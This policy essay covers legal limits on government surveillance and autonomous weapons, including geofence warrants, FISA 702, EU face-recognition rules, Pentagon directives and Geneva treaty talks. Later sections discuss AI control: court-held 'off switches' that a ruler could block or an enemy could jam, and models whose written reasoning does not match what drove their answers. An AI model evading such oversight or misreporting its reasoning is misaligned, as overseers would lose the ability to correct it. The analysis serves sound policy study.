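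After a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, was robbed in 2019, police used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone that was in a given area at a given time. In *Chatrie v. United States*, on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data this way was a search, even though Google already held it (WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026)). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Justice Samuel Alito dissented. The ruling does not ban geofence warrants. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the justices left the appeals court to decide whether this one was reasonable.

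Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* reads the decision as a two-part test. The third-party doctrine no longer applies if the data is highly sensitive and the customer did not share it mainly for the company's own use. ICE searches bank reports a million times a year, and on that reading those reports may still be unprotected, because a bank needs its customers' transaction data to do its own work.

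Both cases were about data that the government had demanded, and Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* points out that neither decided whether an agency needs a warrant to buy location data from a broker. An agency needs probable cause to demand the data. Agencies argue that buying it avoids the Fourth Amendment entirely, according to Project Salt Box's *To locate targets, ICE turns to the industry tracking Americans' phones*. Immigration agencies cut back on such data under President Biden, but ICE has since returned to it. A lawyer at the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The Independent that this was "probably unconstitutional".

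*Chatrie* weakens the agencies' argument, since a person's interest in keeping their movements private does not disappear when an app sells the records. But a court could still decide that the government may buy what anyone else can buy. A suitable case may also take years to reach the courts, because defendants often never learn that purchased data started the investigation.

Congress could settle the matter sooner. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would require a warrant, passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but not the Senate. The ACLU notes that Montana has since passed its own law against such purchases by state and local police. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* lists two more federal bills that would end purchases without a warrant, the SAFE Act and the Government Surveillance Reform Act.

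The best objection to these bills is that private companies and foreign governments could still buy the data, so the police would be almost the only ones who could not. That is a good reason to restrict what brokers may sell to anyone, but a weaker reason to let the police keep buying it, because police, unlike advertisers, can arrest the people whose data they buy.

Cameras raise a different problem, because police have generally been free to watch public streets. But in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had flown planes over the city to record the movements of nearly everyone outdoors in daylight. License plate readers record much less, and courts have mostly let police search the readers' data without a warrant. Nobody knows how many cameras a network would need before a court treated it like the planes.

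### Reading foreigners' messages, and Americans' too

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the calls and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. The agencies also collect the messages Americans send to those foreigners, and officials can search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant.

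FISA Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection under it continued. A special court approves the scope of collection once a year, and its March approval stays valid until it expires, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore and extend the law. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include an extension in the annual defence bill.

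Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes that plan as a way to renew the programme before a new Democratic majority can reform it. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two of the plan's backers, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are Democrats. The main reform, which would require a warrant to search for Americans' messages, failed in the House in 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie.

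Officials object that they often search for an American early in an investigation, before they have the evidence for a warrant, for example to find out whether foreign hackers have attacked that person. An exception for likely victims would meet much of this objection. A harder problem is that the proposed warrant rule applies to searches for particular people. If a language model read the whole collection and flagged whoever looked suspicious, no official would have searched for a particular person until the model had produced a name.

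### Live face recognition in Europe

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on identification. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

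A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and, if they do not get it, stop and delete the results.

The ban covers only live use. When police run a face from recorded video through a database, the Act treats the software as "high-risk", so suppliers must test and document it and people must oversee its use. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2, 2027. The delay does not affect the ban on live use.

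A bigger gap is that the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Act could therefore cover cameras and software when police use them to look for a burglar, but not when a security service uses the same ones to look for an extremist. Governments have a lot of room to decide whether a protest organiser is a police matter or a national security one.

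Campaigners wanted a complete ban on live face recognition in public. The strongest objection is that a few hours of scanning at railway stations might save a kidnapped child. But police can do this only if the cameras, software and connections are already in place, and they can then look for someone else by changing the watchlist. Only the court's approval distinguishes the two uses, so how safe the exceptions are depends on how independent a country's courts are.

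Britain is outside the EU and has no law specifically about police face recognition. Its police rely on general policing powers, data protection law and their own policies. The United States has no specific federal law either. Limits there come from state and city rules, settlements such as Detroit's, and policies that an agency can withdraw.

### The laws of war and the review of new weapons

In war, attackers must aim only at military targets and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. They must also do everything feasible to verify the target. These rules apply to every weapon, but they bind people and states, not machines, so a commander can break them by sending a machine that cannot tell soldiers from farmers.

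Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. States do not have to publish their reviews, no outside body checks them, and many countries have no known review procedure.

A software update can change how a weapon picks its targets after the weapon's review is over. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that diplomats have been negotiating in Geneva, says states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), the campaign group's statement to the same talks, asks for this part of the draft to become binding.

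### A directive that the Pentagon can rewrite

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this when the military need is urgent. The directive applies to the Pentagon and the armed forces, not to the police, ICE or the CIA.

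The first version, in 2012, was meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The 2023 rewrite lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. A rule against malfunctions is useful, but it offers little protection when a weapon works as designed and is used to carry out an illegal order.

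On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive. The Pentagon must now also review it every year, according to CSIS. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the "compressed" timeframe, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

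A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this fast, and Just Security argued in July that people routinely confuse the directive's categories, which an update could fix. But 90 days is very little time to rewrite the rules for testing weapons that can kill the wrong people when they fail.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that the Pentagon could also rescind the directive at any time, and recommends that Congress write its own rules. Congress has taken small steps. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, and a Senate committee has approved further rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

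Congress could put only the basic duties into law, such as human judgement, realistic testing and notice to Congress, and leave the technical details to the directive. This would address the usual objection to a statute, that it would be out of date within a few years and that Congress is slow to amend laws.

### Why targeting software does not count as a weapon

The 2025 Geneva draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person set the type of target in advance, so the draft would probably cover Israel's Harpy.

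Maven would fall outside the definition because a person chooses the target, a commander approves the strike, and a separate aircraft carries it out. Any one of those human steps is enough to exclude a system, even if the person spends 45 seconds on it. The Pentagon's definition has the same effect.

The Geneva wording is slightly narrower than the Pentagon's, which does not mention identifying targets. Suppose one program compiles a list of vehicles and a drone then attacks whatever is on the list. A government could argue that the drone does not identify anything and that the program is not a weapon. The words "functionally integrated" might defeat that argument, but only if the program and the drone are closely connected.

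Widening the definition to include such software, as CSIS wants, would bring targeting systems under weapons testing and review. But the wider definition would be hard to limit, because digital maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets of fuel supplies also help officers choose targets. Countries already struggle to agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and they are unlikely to agree on one that covers much of the software a headquarters uses.

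It may be easier to regulate decision-support software separately. The duty to verify targets already applies to the officers who use it, and Article 36 covers "means or method" of warfare as well as weapons, so lawyers could read it to include targeting software. A non-binding political declaration, which the United States issued in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed, also covers decision support. But no treaty contains a specific duty for this kind of software, such as a limit on how old a target record can be when an officer approves a strike.

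### Two more years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. According to a United Nations transcript, its expert group adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after three years of work. The report sets out elements of a possible agreement but leaves open whether the agreement would be binding.

The December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should also restrict a weapon's types of targets, the area and duration of its operation, and the number of attacks it can make by itself. They should make sure that they can deactivate it in time and take steps to reduce automation bias.

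The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supported the July 2026 version as a basis for a treaty but wanted two additions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and be back in civilian use by the afternoon, whereas a tank is always military equipment. The objection to banning weapons that target people is that infantry do most of the fighting in many wars. A defender short of soldiers, as Ukraine is, would have to give up machines that could stop attacking infantry without a person's approval.

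On November 21 the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Decisions need consensus, so any country can block them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

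Even countries that accept the text can read it narrowly. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the text's references to human control created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey also opposes using the work as a basis for a binding treaty.

The countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. This would be faster, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Five NATO countries that border Russia decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they felt threatened. A treaty without the main drone makers could still make autonomous weapons less acceptable, though it would probably not stop a side from using them in a war if it thought it needed them.

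A treaty under this convention would also not cover the case the refusal argument is about. The convention deals with armed conflict and expressly leaves out riots and similar disturbances, so a government that sent armed robots against marchers like those in Leipzig would not break it. The ICRC warns that police could end up with weapons built to target people, and that using them would probably violate human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort.

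### Private agreements and chip rules

No law limits how much computing power a government may use to watch or fight people. Contracts and export controls set some limits, but the public often cannot read the contracts. Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon was publicly known, but the term that bars the companies from suspending Israel's access came out only through leaked documents. The Pentagon's disagreement with Anthropic became public only because relations between them broke down, and courts have since divided over whether the Pentagon could punish a supplier for the terms it sets.

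A contract is a poor substitute for a law, even when its terms are good. It binds only the two sides that sign it, so a person under surveillance usually cannot enforce it, and they can change it without telling anyone else. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of what the customer asked its model to do. A supplier could therefore forbid mass surveillance and not know that the customer was using the model for it.

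Another weakness of the Pentagon's preferred term, "all lawful uses", is that it allows anything the law does not forbid, including the analysis of location data that an agency has bought without a warrant.

Export controls are public, but they limit foreign rivals, not the government that writes them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants democracies to jointly tighten controls on chips and chip-making machines, and to require every member of the group to reject AI-powered repression. That condition would link access to chips to how a government treats its own people. It would also be the hardest part of the plan to uphold, because a coalition that wanted as many allies as possible against China would be tempted to overlook what some of them did at home. Amodei's company would also sell to the coalition's members.

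### No review of the combined system

Every part of a surveillance system could pass its own review without anyone asking what the parts can do together. Suppose a federal agency buys phone location data, adds a face-matching app, feeds both into software that maps suspects, and sends drones to the addresses. Procurement officials review the data purchase, privacy staff assess the app, and aviation regulators check that the drones will not hit a plane. The mapping software may escape strict checks because officials classify only the language model inside it, as DHS did with ELITE.

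Military systems have the same gap. Lawyers review each weapon, and Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous ones, but no rule requires a review of the combined system when, for example, a thousand drones are connected to Maven. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* does give one official authority over developing, buying and fielding most kinds of unmanned vehicles and their software, except those in the largest existing programmes.

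A combined review would have to determine how many people the whole system could find, arrest or attack in a day, how many officials would have to agree, and who could stop it. No American law or international agreement requires anyone to answer those questions. Agencies connect new data and software all the time, so reviewing every change would be endless. A legislature could limit the requirement to connections that greatly increase the number of people an agency could act against with the same staff.

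### The case for secrecy and speed

Governments have real reasons to resist many of these rules. An enemy who learns which patterns a targeting system looks for can avoid them, and one who knows that a drone stops when it loses a signal will jam the signal. Speed also matters when targets can move. The Pentagon announced an "AI-first" agenda at "wartime speed" in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In October a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy", according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026). That position is hard to dispute when a drone can arrive in seconds.

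Forethought favours stricter rules but concedes that some would slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy is pointless if it then loses to a foreign power.

These arguments are strong for some decisions and weak for others. An agency that buys a year of location records does not need to act quickly. A law can make an exception for emergencies, as a supporter of the SAFE Act pointed out in the Congressional Record in response to the complaint that warrants would slow everything down. The need for secrecy also varies. A military has to hide its current targets and the limits of its sensors, but it could publish how many people approve a strike, how often they reject a recommendation and how old a target record may be. If those figures are too sensitive to publish, it could show them to legislators with security clearance.

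### A ban at home and an off switch

Amodei would allow fully autonomous weapons for defence against foreign enemies, such as Russia in Ukraine, but ban them at home, including in law enforcement. American law already limits the army's role in policing, though exceptions passed by Congress let a president use troops against an insurrection.

A domestic ban on autonomous weapons looks like the easiest of the major proposals to adopt. American police have no such weapons to give up, and the ban would not restrict the army abroad. It would need an exception for systems that shoot down drones over a stadium or an airport. The ICRC's wording would allow those systems, because it prohibits only weapons that target people.

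The ban's main weakness is the word "fully", because a swarm of drones would be legal if one official had approved its list of 500 people. The army would also still have the machines for use abroad, and some weapons need only a change of settings to work without an operator. The ban would make an order to use them at home clearly illegal, which would help people who wanted to refuse, but only if the order could not be carried out without them.

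For that reason Amodei also wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to be accountable to courts, legislation and senior officials. A court or legal review panel could have an "off switch", developers could train the systems to respond to legitimate oversight, or both.

Amodei does not describe how the switch would work. If it relies on a stop signal from the court, a ruler who controls the network can block the signal. The machines could instead stop by themselves unless the court regularly renewed their permission, but any choice of how long a permission lasts carries a risk. A 24-hour permission would give someone who seizes power up to a day of obedient robots, while South Korea's parliament needed only about three hours to vote down martial law. If permissions lasted one hour, an enemy could disable an army by jamming its communications for an hour. Short permissions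 would suit weapons kept at home and long ones would suit weapons at the front, as long as no single commander could switch a weapon from one to the other.

Judges would also have to act much faster than usual. The injunction against ICE in Oregon came more than three months after the arrest that led to the case. A panel on permanent duty could be quicker, but its members would be obvious targets for threats, bribes and hackers, and a president might get to choose them.

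Amodei's least technical idea is that anyone facing action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That access could help someone contest a fine or a benefits decision, but it would be less help to a person whom ICE arrests in the morning and moves to another state by the evening.

### AI that follows the law, and people who must agree

Forethought would extend its proposal for law-abiding military AI to other government systems, under the name "law-following AI". Nobody has settled which laws these systems should follow or how confident a model must be that an order is illegal before refusing it. A narrower version would only forbid models from helping to undermine the constitution.

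A law-abiding model might refuse to help with a coup, if its training held. It would be much less useful against surveillance, because so much surveillance is legal or legally unsettled. If asked to trace every protester through purchased phone data, the model could reasonably conclude that no court had forbidden it, and comply.

Another proposal is to require several people to authorise a large operation, as militaries do for nuclear weapons. This works best if they do not all owe their jobs to the same person or rely on the same information. The rule also has to specify whether one refusal is enough to stop the operation. If it is, a single frightened or corrupt official can block a country's defence. If a majority decides, a plotter needs the support of only that majority. The delay from collecting approvals would be tolerable for a planned campaign but dangerous for air defence.

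Forethought also suggests limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, which is another form of minimum staffing rule. If each person could command at most 20 armed robots, a force of 1,000 would need 50 commanders. If each commander had a 10% chance of reporting an illegal plot, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it would be more than 99%. A plotter would try to choose loyal commanders, so the real chance would be lower, but choosing 50 without a mistake is much harder than commanding the whole force alone.

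A minimum number of human operators has a precedent in civil aviation, where regulators still require two pilots in an airliner although software does most of the flying. Critics could object that a minimum removes much of the benefit of using machines. Ukraine could not sustain one at the front, and an enemy with no such rule could field more robots with the same number of people. This objection is much weaker for domestic policing, because police are not competing with another army. Officials could still obey the rule on paper by hiring 50 people to press a button when told, so the law would have to protect anyone who refused.

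### Audits by the legislature

Legislators can check what a government did afterwards, even when there was no time for them to approve it first. Forethought wants the law to require the government to keep complete logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious entries to a court or a congressional committee. Congress's audit office, GAO, would get more capacity to examine national security systems, and whistleblowers in secret programmes could talk to Congress freely.

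Storing these records would cost almost nothing. At one megabyte per target, a day's records for 5,000 targets would take up five gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The records would also have helped investigators after Minab. Forethought argues that AI is easier to audit than people because models write out their reasoning. This is only partly true, because that reasoning does not always match what produced the model's answer. A log would still show what the model recommended and how long the officer looked at it.

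The main objection to an audit is that it comes too late for the people in the building. It would also create a detailed record of military decisions that foreign spies would want to steal. And the agencies would hold the logs, so a president who did not want an audit could delay it for years by citing secrecy. Congress can respond by withholding money through the annual defence bill. It is more likely to do so when the president's opponents control it, as they soon will.

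Unlike the other proposals, an audit does not slow down strikes or arrests. Armies and police forces would find it hard to argue that keeping a record made them less safe.
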